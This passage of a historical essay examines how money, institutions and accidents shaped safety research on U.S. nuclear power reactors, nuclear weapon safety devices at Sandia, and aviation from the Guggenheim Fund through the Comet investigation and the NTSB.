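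These figures don't show what share of power plant spending went to safety, because the budget of the division that paid for the research also covered reactors for submarines, merchant ships and rockets. The trend is clearer for the breeder reactor, the Commission's favorite project. The physicist Thomas Cochran, a critic of the program, calculated that the breeder's share of federal energy research rose from 37 to 45 percent over four years at about this time. He noted that the true share may have been higher, because the Commission had diverted many of its general safety programs to the breeder's problems.

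The federal budget was tight in these years because of the Vietnam War and new social programs. The Bureau of the Budget also asked why the cost of the Commission's safety research should keep rising when the Commission was licensing reactors it had judged safe. The Commission replied that many questions remained open and that a construction permit was not a license to operate. It avoided an outright cut but did not get the increases it wanted.

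Milton Shaw, who ran the reactor development division, then had to divide the money. The commissioners and their overseers in Congress wanted a breeder reactor quickly because they thought it would provide almost unlimited energy. Shaw cut light-water safety research and spent more on the breeder's safety. The regulatory staff, which had to judge whether light-water plants were safe, had no research budget of its own. Stephen Hanauer, a regulatory adviser, recalled in the advisory committee's minutes, held by the NRC, that he had asked Shaw's division to redirect just $100,000 to safety work. The division was slow to help until the need became undeniable.

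The manufacturers had more money than before and spent some of it on testing their own cooling systems, but they refused to take over the Commission's program. They believed that their designs already had ample safety margins and that the Commission should pay to answer questions it had raised. In 1968 Theodore Rockwell, who led an industry group on reactor safety, complained that the program concentrated on an instantaneous and complete break of the largest pipe, an accident he said would never happen.

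Regulators were also short of staff. Between 1965 and 1970 their staff grew by about 50 percent, while their caseload of licenses and inspections grew by about 600 percent. In that sense, the boom reduced safety work on each reactor even where the total increased.

### A test reactor thirteen years late

The most important experiment was the Loss-of-Fluid Test, or LOFT, a small reactor in Idaho in which engineers would deliberately cause a loss-of-coolant accident. In 1963 the Commission hoped to have it ready by 1965, but the main test was repeatedly delayed.

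| When officials made the estimate | Expected date of the main test |
|---|---|
| January 1964 | By the winter of 1968 |
| July 1965 | April 1969 |
| September 1967 | 1971 |
| Early 1970 | Late 1974 |
| Actual first test with a nuclear core | December 1978 |

Money was only part of the reason for LOFT's delays. Its budget rose from $1.2 million in fiscal 1964 to an estimated $5.2 million in 1966, and kept rising. Its contractor, the Phillips Petroleum Company, managed the project badly and did not recruit enough good engineers. In 1967 the Commission also changed the experiment's purpose. It had planned to let the core melt and study what happened, but decided to test emergency cooling instead because that was becoming more important. The redesign almost stopped construction for two years.

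Shaw further delayed LOFT by insisting that its builders meet strict quality standards. His argument was reasonable, since a test that failed because of a bad valve would reveal little about emergency cooling. But a nuclear plant had to meet as many as 5,000 engineering standards, and professional bodies had written only about 100 specifically for reactors. Phillips replied that LOFT was a test device, not a commercial plant, and that the extra work would delay it without much benefit.

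The dispute was partly about what safety research is for. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle*, a history of the site, Shaw wanted to prevent accidents with sound parts and reliable backup systems, and saw little point in studying accidents he expected these measures to prevent. Others wanted to understand a core melt well enough to design reactors that could survive one. Some in Idaho suspected Shaw of taking LOFT's money for the breeder. The site laid off scientists while a new contractor was hiring other people for LOFT, and Idaho's governor protested.

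So LOFT was held back by its limited ability to use funding as well as by a shortage of money. A larger budget in 1966 would not have provided a competent contractor or a stable plan. Steady funding would still have helped the smaller experiments that LOFT depended on, which the Commission suspended or ended for lack of money.

### The Idaho tests and the hearings

One of those smaller experiments gave the first serious warning. In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four tests on a model with an electrically heated core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. High steam pressure kept the emergency water from reaching the core, and about 90 percent of it flowed out through the break.

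The model was a poor copy of a commercial plant. It had one loop of cooling pipes where real reactors had two to four, so the water had fewer ways to reach the core. But the result surprised the people who ran the test, which meant their methods of predicting an accident were unreliable. At about the same time, scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that cladding could swell by more than 100 percent, where industry tests had suggested at most 60. It could also become brittle after two minutes at 2,500 degrees Fahrenheit, or 35 minutes at 1,950, although manufacturers had claimed it would survive up to 2,700.

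The Commission was poorly prepared to follow up. Hanauer, who led its internal review, learned that eight of the twelve researchers supporting LOFT would lose their jobs without more money. Workers had already dismantled the test model to build a better one, and there was no money to reassemble it. The Commission's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, asked the White House budget office for emergency funds and got $2 million. George Kavanagh, the official who oversaw reactor work, told Congress that the Commission needed $30 million to $40 million more.

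Officials also tried to keep the results secret, even from the congressional committee that supervised them, but the Washington Post reported the tests in May 1971. In June, before Hanauer's group had finished its work, the Commission issued interim rules. Cladding could not exceed 2,300 degrees in an accident, and manufacturers had to assume that emergency water injected while the reactor was still emptying would be lost. As a result, some plants would have to run at lower power, by an estimated 7 or 8 percent at two reactors in Florida. Within about seven months, a cheap experiment had changed how companies operated large reactors.

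William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety research at Oak Ridge, warned the Commission that the interim rules' limit of 2,300 degrees might not always keep the cladding from becoming brittle, and wrote of "the wide gaps in our knowledge." The Commission began public hearings on the rules in January 1972. They lasted 135 days over a year and a half, produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript, and showed that the Commission's own experts disagreed about whether the interim rules were sound. The final rules of December 1973 made modest but important changes, including lowering the temperature limit to 2,200 degrees.

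The hearings also made it harder to defend letting Shaw, the breeder's chief promoter, control safety research. In 1973 a new chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, moved that research into a separate division, and Shaw resigned. In 1974 Congress abolished the Commission and divided its work between a development agency and the NRC, which opened in January 1975 with its own research office. Regulators could now pay for the experiments they needed without asking the people developing the next reactor. This reform followed a public scandal, after money had been flowing into the industry for a decade.

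### Estimating the odds of an accident

During the dispute, the Commission started a study to estimate the probabilities and consequences of a major reactor accident. Until then, it had judged reactors by whether they could withstand certain severe accidents, without knowing how likely those accidents were. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) recounts that in March 1972 Hanauer met Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whom the Commission had recruited to make the estimates. The Commission's experts wanted such estimates both for regulation and to persuade the public that nuclear power was safe, according to the publisher's description of *Safe Enough?*, Wellock's history of these efforts.

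Rasmussen's team combined two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works or fails. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of one system to the broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. Engineers estimate how often each part fails and each mistake occurs, then multiply the probabilities along the branches.

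Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, and either of two emergency pumps can cool the core. If each pump fails to start one time in 100, independently of the other, both fail one time in 10,000, and the core melts once in 10 million years. But if one in ten pump failures has a cause that disables both pumps, such as a loss of electricity, both fail about one time in 1,000, and the core melts once in a million years. The estimated risk of a meltdown therefore depends heavily on whether the analysts have found the shared causes.

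The final Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) came out in 1975. It examined a plant in Virginia and one in Pennsylvania, and estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. This was higher than many engineers had assumed, but the study also concluded that most melts would do far less harm to the public than earlier worst-case studies had suggested.

The most useful finding for safety research was that the sudden break of the largest pipe, which had occupied regulators since 1966, contributed little to the risk. Small leaks and ordinary disturbances, such as the loss of a pump, contributed much more when equipment failures or operators' mistakes made them worse. Rockwell had been right that the Commission was concentrating on an unlikely accident, but he was wrong to conclude that it needed less research, because the more likely accidents had received too little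 attention.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977) challenged the government's use of WASH-1400 as proof that reactors were safe. In 1978 an NRC-appointed review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the study's method but found that the study greatly understated the uncertainty in its numbers. The group also urged the NRC to pay more attention to small leaks, disturbances and human error. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary.

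### Three Mile Island

Two months later, on March 28, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at a reactor on Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a routine disturbance. The reactor shut down, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure. The valve then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The emergency cooling system started automatically, as designed, but the operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water, and cut the flow. About half of the core melted. The containment building held most of the radioactive material, and the release to the surrounding area was small.

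WASH-1400 had identified this general kind of accident, in which an ordinary disturbance leads to a small leak and human error makes it worse. Wellock writes that this restored the study's reputation. But Rasmussen's team had not predicted the accident itself. The team had studied reactors from other manufacturers, and its estimates of human error mostly covered skipped or bungled steps, not trained operators turning off a working safety system because they misunderstood the situation.

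The accident also casts some doubt on the study's main estimate of 1 core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. American commercial reactors had by then run for a combined 400 to 500 years, so at that rate the chance of even one core melt was about 2 percent. At the upper end of the study's range, roughly 3 per 10,000 reactor-years, it was about 13 percent. One accident cannot prove the estimate wrong, but it fits the Lewis group's view that the real uncertainty was wider than the study's range.

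In September 1977, a much less damaging incident had exposed the same problem at an Ohio reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The same kind of valve stuck open, and the operators there also cut the emergency water, but the plant was running at low power and they found the problem in time. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox urged the company to warn its customers, but no clear instruction reached Three Mile Island before the accident. Learning this lesson did not require a larger research budget, but the company and the NRC had no reliable way of getting it to operators.

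After the accident, the NRC required better training, instruments and control rooms, and gave much more weight to small failures. A presidential commission urged the industry to set higher standards for itself. In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects its members' plants, compares their performance and circulates lessons from events like the one in Ohio. It was the industry's largest collective safety effort until then, and it came during a slump in orders for new reactors.

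Utilities had a strong reason to cooperate, because another accident anywhere might have led the public to demand that every reactor close. In the race models, firms that share such a danger still hurry, because each wants to beat the others. But most American utilities sold electricity in separate territories and had little to gain from a neighbor's trouble. INPO is therefore better evidence of how an industry responds to an accident when its firms are not racing than of how rivals would respond.

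### Were the early margins wide enough?

Defenders of the Commission argue that the delays in research did little harm because engineers had designed reactors so cautiously. The LOFT tests eventually supported this argument. In the first test with a nuclear core, in December 1978, the emergency water reached the fuel, and the cladding stayed far below the 2,200-degree limit and cooler than computer models had predicted. Years later, Walker concluded that the outstanding questions about emergency cooling had turned out to be solvable with time, money and effort. At Three Mile Island, containment held although much of the core had melted.

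Regulators also imposed some of this caution against the industry's wishes. In November 1965 the advisory committee warned that the steel vessels holding the cores of large reactors might break, and asked for better manufacture and inspection. Manufacturers called the danger imaginary, but the Commission issued stricter guidelines in 1967. By the following summer, less than three years after the warning and before the large plants opened, the committee was satisfied that vessels had become much more reliable. For the later 1960s, it is therefore too sweeping to say, as Hamblin (2023) does in *Thomas R. Wellock. Safe Enough?*, a review of Wellock's book, that the early Commission did little to impose safety standards and often bowed to manufacturers.

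The safety margins in the reactors that eventually ran came partly from the research. Some plants had lower power limits because of the Idaho tests, and others had larger cooling systems because the advisory committee had asked for them. Their good record therefore cannot show that the designs of 1966 would have been safe without that work. LOFT's early tests dealt with a large pipe break, but the operators at Three Mile Island destroyed a reactor without one. The reactor had been in commercial service for three months, and the cleanup cost about $1 billion. LOFT's engineers turned to small leaks only after that accident.

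The evidence from LOFT indicated that the safety margins against a large pipe break were adequate, but the Commission could not have known this when it licensed the plants. About 70 power reactors were already operating by the December 1978 test, and a bad result would have forced their owners to cut power, rebuild the cooling systems or shut the reactors down.

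## Nuclear weapons: safety devices and locks

The Atomic Energy Commission, which cut safety research for power reactors, also produced U.S. nuclear weapons, and its weapons work was seldom short of money. *Atomic Boom and Bust* (Air Force Magazine, 2010) charts official counts of the stockpile, which grew from about 300 weapons in 1950 to 2,400 in 1955 and 18,600 in 1960. It peaked at 31,255 in 1967, according to the U.S. Department of Energy (2024). The Commission's engineers invented good safety devices, but the government sometimes took more than a decade to put them into existing weapons.

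Many of these devices came from Sandia, the laboratory in New Mexico that designs most of the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons. William Stevens, an engineer who worked there until 1985, tells their history in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (2001), where S2C stands for safety, security and use control. Eric Schlosser, who wrote *Command and Control*, considers it the best history of nuclear weapons safety, according to the National Security Archive (2022), which obtained a declassified copy. But Stevens took part in many of the disputes he describes, so his account of the military's motives may be biased.

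The number of weapon projects at Sandia rose sharply in 1950, and the laboratory could not hire electrical engineers fast enough. In 1952 it set up a group to coordinate the few it had. Stevens writes that the government held weapons research spending roughly constant in real terms for several decades after 1958. Engineers could expect to spend their whole careers on weapons and to learn of any flaws later found in their designs.

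The table shows when four safety and security features became available and when weapons first carried them.

| Feature | Working design | Requirement | First fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches that sense flight | About 1958 | 1959, by Sandia's own policy | 1959 to 1961 |
| Coded locks | 1960 | 1962, for weapons in NATO | About 1961 |
| Isolated firing circuit | 1972 | 1968, as a numerical safety standard | 1977 |
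| Explosive that resists fire and impact | By 1978 | 1983, with exceptions | 1979 |

Only the flight-sensing switches and the coded locks entered service before the stockpile peaked.

### Always and never

A nuclear weapon should always work when the president orders its use and never explode otherwise. Sandia engineers still call these requirements "always" and "never," as in Brewer's *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process* (2018). They can conflict, because a switch that blocks accidental signals may also fail to pass a real one.

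Suppose a switch lets through 1 in 1,000 accidental signals and fails in 1 of every 1,000 real uses. With a second, independent switch, only 1 in a million accidental signals gets through, and failures in use rise only to about 2 in 1,000. In the early 1950s a joint military and civilian committee had decided that 1 dud in 100 was acceptable, which left room for the extra failures from such switches. Many later objections to safety features were about speed, range or explosive power.

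Early nuclear weapons were simpler to protect from accidents because crews kept the nuclear material in a separate capsule and inserted it only in preparation for an attack, usually in the air. Without the capsule, an accident could not cause a nuclear explosion. In the mid-1950s designers began to replace these weapons with sealed ones, in which a shell of high explosive permanently surrounds the nuclear material. The sealed design came from capability research and used scarce material more efficiently, but it meant there was always some chance that an accident would set off a weapon, a danger that safety research then had to reduce.

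To produce a nuclear explosion, the shell must squeeze the core evenly from all sides. A fire or a crash would most likely set off the explosive at one point and squeeze the core unevenly. A weapon is "one-point safe" if such an accident has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing a nuclear explosion equal to more than four pounds of TNT. The Defense Department set this standard in 1968, and the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), the report of a panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell, reprints it. Even a one-point-safe weapon can scatter plutonium when its ordinary explosive goes off, and people who inhale the dust may develop cancer.

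### Switches and coded locks

Around 1958, Sandia's engineers began designing switches that close only when they sense the conditions of real use, such as the acceleration of a missile. The next year, Sandia's managers decided to put them into every suitable weapon, including those already in Europe, at a cost of several million dollars. Stevens mentions no accident or law that forced this decision. One part had to be accurate to 20 millionths of an inch, and Stevens counts the invention of the clean room among the contributions to the work.

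Some of Sandia's design teams resented the order as interference. The military was also unhappy, partly because Sandia had nicknamed the devices "goofproofers." Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel.

In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke apart near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two four-megaton bombs. One of them went through nearly all of its arming sequence on the way down. Sandia's investigators concluded that a single switch, set to "safe," had prevented a nuclear explosion. Safety devices that sense flight were little help, because a bomb that falls from a broken aircraft experiences much the same conditions as one dropped on purpose.

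Coded locks grew out of the same research. Demolition charges don't fly, so a switch that senses flight wouldn't work in them. Don Wilkes, a Sandia engineer, had invented a switch that could instead respond to a particular series of electrical pulses from outside the weapon. In December 1960, Harold Agnew of the Los Alamos laboratory traveled as scientific adviser with a congressional committee worried about who controlled American weapons in Europe. He realized that a coded switch could stop an allied army, or a deranged soldier, from using those weapons.

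The National Security Archive reports that President Kennedy stopped sending weapons to NATO allies until plans for installing locks were under way. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) then ordered locks for all weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those held by American forces. The Atomic Energy Commission received an extra $23 million for the work, about as much as it later spent in a year on light-water reactor safety research. Some missile units had already received their first lock kits about seven months after an earlier grant.

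The locks had powerful opponents. Some government studies in 1961 concluded that they were unnecessary because guards and procedures were sufficient. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. At the military's insistence, officials changed the locks' name from "prescribed" to "permissive" action links. Money paid for the locks, but they spread quickly because the president wanted them and Sandia had a working switch before anyone asked for one.

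### What Palomares and Thule changed

In January 1966 a B-52 collided with a refueling aircraft over Palomares, Spain, and four hydrogen bombs fell. The conventional explosives in two of them detonated and scattered plutonium over several hundred acres. Two years later another B-52 crashed near Thule, Greenland, and the conventional explosives in all four of its bombs detonated. None of the six detonations caused a nuclear explosion. This was encouraging, but six cases were too few to confirm that the odds of a nuclear explosion were as low as one in a million. Even if the odds had been one in ten for each bomb, the chance of no nuclear explosion in six detonations would have been slightly more than half.

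In 1968 the government stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air. This was its fastest response, and it needed no research. According to the House Armed Services Committee panel, no American weapon scattered plutonium in an accident between then and 1990.

The Defense Department also issued numerical safety standards in March and April 1968. The chance of a malfunction setting off a weapon could be at most one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million in each accident. The requirements for the first sealed weapons had been between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 100,000. Stevens dates the work on the new standards to 1967, after Palomares and before Thule, which suggests that Thule did not prompt them, despite the timing of their release.

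Sandia set up an organization for weapon design safety in 1968, and by 1972 its engineers had a design that could meet the accident standard. The design places the parts that fire the weapon behind a barrier that keeps out stray electricity. Power can enter only through two "strong links," switches built to stay open in an accident. One closes in response to a specific coded signal from the operator, and the other in response to the motion of a proper flight. Each should fail to block power in fewer than 1 in 1,000 accidents, so two independent links together meet the standard.

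A hot enough fire might destroy both strong links together, so the design includes a "weak link," a part that is needed for detonation and breaks at a lower temperature than the strong links. The weapon should stop working before the fire can defeat the strong links. In *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (2011), Donnell attributes Sandia's approach to lessons from accidents, incidents and tests.

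This system does not stop the ordinary explosive from scattering plutonium, as it did at Palomares. A less sensitive explosive, which entered the stockpile in 1979, makes scattering much less likely in a crash or fire. It detonates at an impact speed of about 1,200 miles per hour, compared with 100 for the conventional kind. But it has about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so a warhead needs more of it.

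All this research benefited from the money spent on making weapons. Sandia's engineers had learned to calculate small probabilities of failure while trying to prevent duds, and they had the equipment to test parts by burning and crushing them. In the late 1980s, supercomputers at the laboratories made it possible to simulate explosions realistically in three dimensions. The simulations showed that some warheads were more likely to explode by accident than anyone had thought. A program with less money might have missed this, although it would also have had fewer weapons at risk of accidents.

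### Why the designs waited

The first bomb with the isolated firing circuit entered service in 1977. Some of those five years were ordinary development time, but most older weapons went without it for much longer. In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a vice president of Sandia, warned the government that seven types of aircraft-delivered weapon needed to be refitted or retired. Stevens calls the response "mostly delaying actions." A presidential task group later found it "distressing" that modifications did not begin until 1984, even though the technical means had been known since 1973.

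Sandia's staff made their case with a display board of weapon parts that they had burned and crushed. According to Stevens, the board infuriated defense officials, including Donald Cotter, who helped manage the stockpile that Sandia was criticizing and chaired the committee that linked the military to the weapons laboratories. Cotter had earlier worked at Sandia, where he championed both the flight-sensing switches and the coded locks.

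Cost explains some of the delay. The House Armed Services Committee panel called the isolated firing circuit relatively simple and inexpensive, but refitting thousands of existing weapons was harder. Many had no room for strong links, according to The President and the Bomb, a website that summarizes a Sandia history of safety devices. The program for improving old weapons had a limited budget, mainly because the government preferred to spend money on new ones. Officials also left old weapons unmodified because they expected to replace them. A refit is poor value for a weapon that will retire in two years, but officials who reason this way every year may never order one.

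Military performance mattered even for new weapons. The first bomb with the isolated firing circuit was for use on F-4 aircraft, which could not send the coded signal to its strong link in flight. The Air Force chose to bypass the strong link when it loaded the bombs, so they stood on alert with one of their two main protections switched off. Stevens had argued for leaving the strong link on until the crew also entered the code for the lock.

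In 1983 officials chose conventional explosive for the warhead of the Navy's new Trident II missile. A safer explosive would have meant about 10 percent less range, seven warheads instead of eight, or less explosive power. Officials judged the safety benefit insignificant because the Navy handled these missiles in isolated places. Their argument was reasonable if an accident was unlikely enough, but by 1990 the panel thought the risk was less certain and called for a review. It noted that safer fuel in the third stage would have reduced the range by less than 4 percent.

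Secrecy also slowed some engineers. The electric detonators used in nuclear weapons stayed classified for years, which Stevens thinks made it harder for specialists elsewhere to appreciate Sandia's approach to safety. The Navy's safety staff long insisted on a part that a commander could physically remove.

Secrecy protected the officials who delayed refits from outside pressure, but it cannot have kept them ignorant of the danger, since Sandia had told them about it. Outside pressure came in May 1990, after the Washington Post had reported on the problems. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990), Energy Department officials told a Senate committee that all the weapons were safe, but the directors of the three weapons laboratories gave testimony that undercut this claim. About two weeks later, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took one of the worst cases,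 a short-range missile called the SRAM-A, off alert bombers. Sandia had been raising concerns about it since 1974.

### The Drell panel

The House panel reported in December that 52 percent of the stockpile had the isolated firing circuit at the start of 1990, and 25 percent had the less sensitive explosive. The stockpile had held about 22,200 weapons a few months earlier, so more than 10,000 lacked the isolated circuit, which had been designed 18 years before. Most of the stockpile would need to be modified or retired to meet current standards.

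The panel did praise the military's care in handling weapons and noted that the government had quickly fixed a serious problem with nuclear artillery shells. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013) estimates that the United States had built about 66,500 nuclear weapons by 2013. None of them has caused an accidental nuclear explosion.

Drell and his colleagues blamed the delays largely on who made the decisions. Safety had seemed less urgent than performance throughout the Cold War. The military service that used a weapon also chaired the group that reviewed its safety, and most of the group's members reported to that service. The panel proposed separate teams to look for dangers in each weapon, which could take unresolved disputes to the secretaries of defense and energy. It asked for adequate and steady funding for safety research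 but said the weapons program as a whole did not need to grow.

According to the Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, most of the panel's concerns had been resolved by the mid-1990s, largely because the government had retired the weapons in question. The Cold War was over, and many of the old weapons left the stockpile without receiving the devices Sandia had designed.

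## Aviation from the 1920s to the 737 MAX

An airline whose planes crash may lose passengers, so safety helps to sell aircraft. Officials who could leave a nuclear weapon unmodified for years faced no such commercial pressure. If money speeds up safety research anywhere, it should therefore do so in aviation. The industry grew rich, and flying became much safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) estimate that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide from 1968 to 1977, and one for every 13.7 million from 2018 to 2022, according to MIT News' *Study*. But crashes prompted much of the research behind this improvement, and some of the most useful funding came in small amounts from people who did not build aircraft.

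### The Guggenheim Fund

Daniel Guggenheim, who had made his fortune in mining and smelting, gave New York University $500,000 for a school of aeronautics in 1925. The next year he founded the Daniel Guggenheim Fund for the Promotion of Aeronautics, which his son Harry, a former Navy flier, directed. According to HistoryNet, both men thought aviation's economic future lay in carrying passengers, who would fly only if they believed it was safe. *The Guggenheim Schools of Aeronautics* (Eberhardt and Komerath, 2009) puts the family's gifts to university aviation programs between 1925 and 1930 at more than $2.6 million, or roughly $50 million in today's money.

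About $1.9 million of this went to seven engineering schools. In the early 1920s only five American schools offered courses in aeronautics, and they struggled to keep teachers. William Boeing had paid for a wind tunnel at the University of Washington in exchange for courses, but the university taught fewer than planned because its instructors kept finding other work. The Fund mostly chose universities that already had small programs, and it often gave them less than they wanted. The California Institute of Technology (Caltech) asked for $500,000 and got $305,000, which it used to build a wind tunnel and hire the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán from Germany.

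These grants increased the field's absorptive capacity, but they funded capability research as much as safety research, and sometimes the same wind tunnel served both. After a wooden-winged airliner crashed in 1931, killing the football coach Knute Rockne, the airline TWA asked manufacturers for an all-metal plane that could take off with one engine dead. Douglas tested its design at Caltech, found that it would be unstable, and swept back the wings. The crash created the demand for this safety research, and Caltech already had the tunnel and the people because of an earlier gift.

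The Fund also offered a $100,000 prize for the safest plane. Time reported that the aim was a plane that would be foolproof, not just safe in skilled hands. Thirteen entrants withdrew, suffered damage or failed to qualify. In January 1930 the judges chose the Curtiss Tanager, a biplane that could fly very slowly without losing lift. Curtiss built only one, and a British competitor accused the company of copying a patented wing slot.

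The Fund had more success with flying in fog. Without a view of the horizon, pilots cannot feel the difference between a steady turn and level flight, so they may spiral into the ground while believing they are flying straight. The Fund set up a laboratory at Mitchel Field, New York, led by James Doolittle, a pilot on loan from the Army, and an MIT professor. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Flying Blind*, they began by studying earlier British and French experiments, one of which used tethered balloons to mark the landing path.

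On September 24, 1929, Doolittle took off, flew a set course and landed with a hood over his seat. One gyroscope showed his heading, another showed an artificial horizon, and a sensitive altimeter gave his height. One radio signal lined him up with the runway, and others marked his distance from it. The flight took 15 minutes. *Flying Blind*, a history by the Federal Aviation Administration, adds that a second pilot sat in front in case of trouble and held his arms above his head to prove he wasn't helping.

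Most of the pieces came from outside the Fund. IEEE's *First Blind Flight* credits the Sperry and Kollsman instrument companies, the Army and the Department of Commerce, among others, and the Bureau of Standards, now NIST, designed the radio beacons. The Fund paid a small team to combine the pieces and test them in flight until they worked. It could do this cheaply because the obstacle was well known and several laboratories had already solved parts of it. Airlines also wanted the result, since fog delayed the mail and canceled flights. They did not have to choose between safety and performance, unlike the Air Force when it bypassed a bomb's strong link.

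Even so, adoption took years. An Army pilot made the first blind flight without a second pilot aboard in 1932, and an American airliner first landed passengers using a radio landing system in 1938.

No crash or law forced the Guggenheims to pay for this work, and the Fund existed before Charles Lindbergh's 1927 Atlantic flight drew investors into aviation. The Fund is therefore good evidence that money can cause safety research. But its grants were small, came from outside the industry, and were made for specific purposes. The Fund had closed by 1930, and its last $300,000 went to the Georgia School of Technology. Its history provides little evidence of how manufacturers used investors' capital.

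### Licenses and public wind tunnels

The Air Commerce Act of 1926 gave manufacturers and airlines a reason to use research findings. It required federal licenses for pilots and aircraft in interstate commerce, and made the Department of Commerce responsible for navigation aids and crash investigations. Much of the industry had asked for the law because reckless operators frightened away other companies' customers as well as their own.

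The government also ran a research organization, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), which later became NASA. NACA's engineers tested wings, engines and propellers, and published results that every manufacturer could use. It also gave small grants, including $4,000 that two Stanford engineers used to build a wind tunnel and compile a large set of measurements of propeller performance. Much of NACA's work in these years made aircraft faster or more efficient. Its example shows that public money could keep knowledge from becoming one company's secret. Sharing knowledge matters more for safety than for speed, because one company's crash hurts the whole industry.

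### The Comet

The British company de Havilland put the first jet airliner, the Comet, into service in May 1952, more than six years before an American competitor. The Comet flew about twice as high as most propeller airliners, so its cabin had to hold a much greater pressure difference. Each flight stretched the thin metal skin and then let it relax. Metal that easily survives one such load may crack after thousands, a process engineers call fatigue.

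De Havilland knew about fatigue and had put a section of the cabin through about 18,000 pressure cycles without a failure. On January 10, 1954, a Comet broke up near the island of Elba, killing 35 people. The airline stopped flying its Comets while engineers made dozens of changes, mostly to guard against fire and other suspected causes. Flights resumed in March. On April 8, another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people.

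The government withdrew the Comet's certificate, and Winston Churchill told officials to spare neither money nor manpower in finding the cause. At the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough, engineers put a whole Comet cabin in a tank and filled both with water. Day and night, they repeatedly pumped more water into the cabin and released it to imitate the pressure changes of flight, while jacks bent the wings. Compressed air would have made the cabin explode when it cracked, destroying the evidence. Water stores little energy because it hardly compresses, so the first crack would remain visible.

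The cabin failed in late June after about 3,060 cycles, some 1,230 of them real flights. A crack had started near the corner of an opening, where stress was much higher than de Havilland had calculated. The two lost aircraft had made about 1,290 and 900 flights. De Havilland's test section had lasted much longer than either aircraft because engineers had earlier loaded it to about twice the normal pressure. That stretched the metal at the corners slightly and left it compressed afterward, which slowed the growth of cracks, so the company's safety research did not reveal the flaw.

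Farnborough found the problem in 11 weeks, while the Atomic Energy Commission's main test of emergency cooling came 13 years late. Money helped, but the laboratory also had fatigue specialists, a clear question and wreckage to check the answer against. A public inquiry under Lord Cohen then examined the evidence, and de Havilland's rivals could read its report of early 1955. Boeing built its 707 with metal straps that could stop a crack from running along the fuselage. In 1956 American regulators introduced rules for "fail-safe" structures, which can still carry the necessary loads after one part has broken.

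The finding came before jets were in wide use, when only about twenty Comets had been built. By then, 56 people had died aboard the two aircraft. The same fault may have killed the 43 people aboard another Comet that broke up near Calcutta in 1953, a crash that investigators had attributed to a storm. De Havilland lost its lead because it had hurried a new technology into service, and its rivals' passengers received much of the benefit of the finding.

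### Turning failures into research

Aviation did not always have such a dependable way of learning from crashes. Under the 1926 law, the department that ran the radio beacons also decided whether a faulty beacon had caused an accident. This conflict of interest became a scandal after a 1935 crash killed Senator Bronson Cutting. The department blamed the airline, but a Senate committee blamed the department. Congress created a separate investigating board in 1938, but it lasted only two years. The present one, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), dates from 1967 and became fully independent in 1975. It can recommend changes but cannot order them, so it has no rules or programs of its own to defend.

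Investigators also need to learn of failures that hurt nobody. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. For much the same reason, operators at Three Mile Island had not been warned about the incident at the Ohio reactor.

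In 1976 NASA began running a confidential reporting system for the FAA. Pilots and controllers can report their mistakes to NASA, which removes names before sharing the reports. The FAA generally does not punish unintentional violations that are reported promptly, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA was a good choice because it had technical experts and no power to revoke licenses. The White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security's *Final Report to President Clinton* (1997) explained that protection is necessary because people withhold information that could get them fired or sued.

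Certification makes manufacturers act on these findings. A manufacturer must show that a design meets the FAA's rules before it can sell the aircraft, and it pays for most of the tests. A new rule therefore makes every manufacturer pay for safety research, including those that would not have done so voluntarily.

Safety research still helps only if somebody acts on it. The FAA greatly expanded its inspections of aging structures only after corrosion that ordinary inspections had missed caused part of the forward fuselage to tear off a Boeing 737 over Hawaii in 1988. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB found more than 15,000 cases since 2021 in which helicopters and airplanes had come close to each other near the airport, and the journalist David Shepardson reports that lawmakers of both parties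 asked why the FAA had not acted on them. A larger research budget would have added little, because the data already existed.

### The 1997 goal

In 1996, a ValuJet plane crashed in Florida and TWA Flight 800 crashed off Long Island, killing 340 people in total. The crashes led to the White House commission chaired by Vice President Al Gore. Many people suspected a bomb on the TWA flight, and that October Congress provided more than $400 million for explosives detectors and other security measures. The NTSB later concluded that vapor in a fuel tank had exploded, probably because of an electrical short circuit. The detectors may have been worth buying, but they did not address the cause of the crash that prompted the funding.

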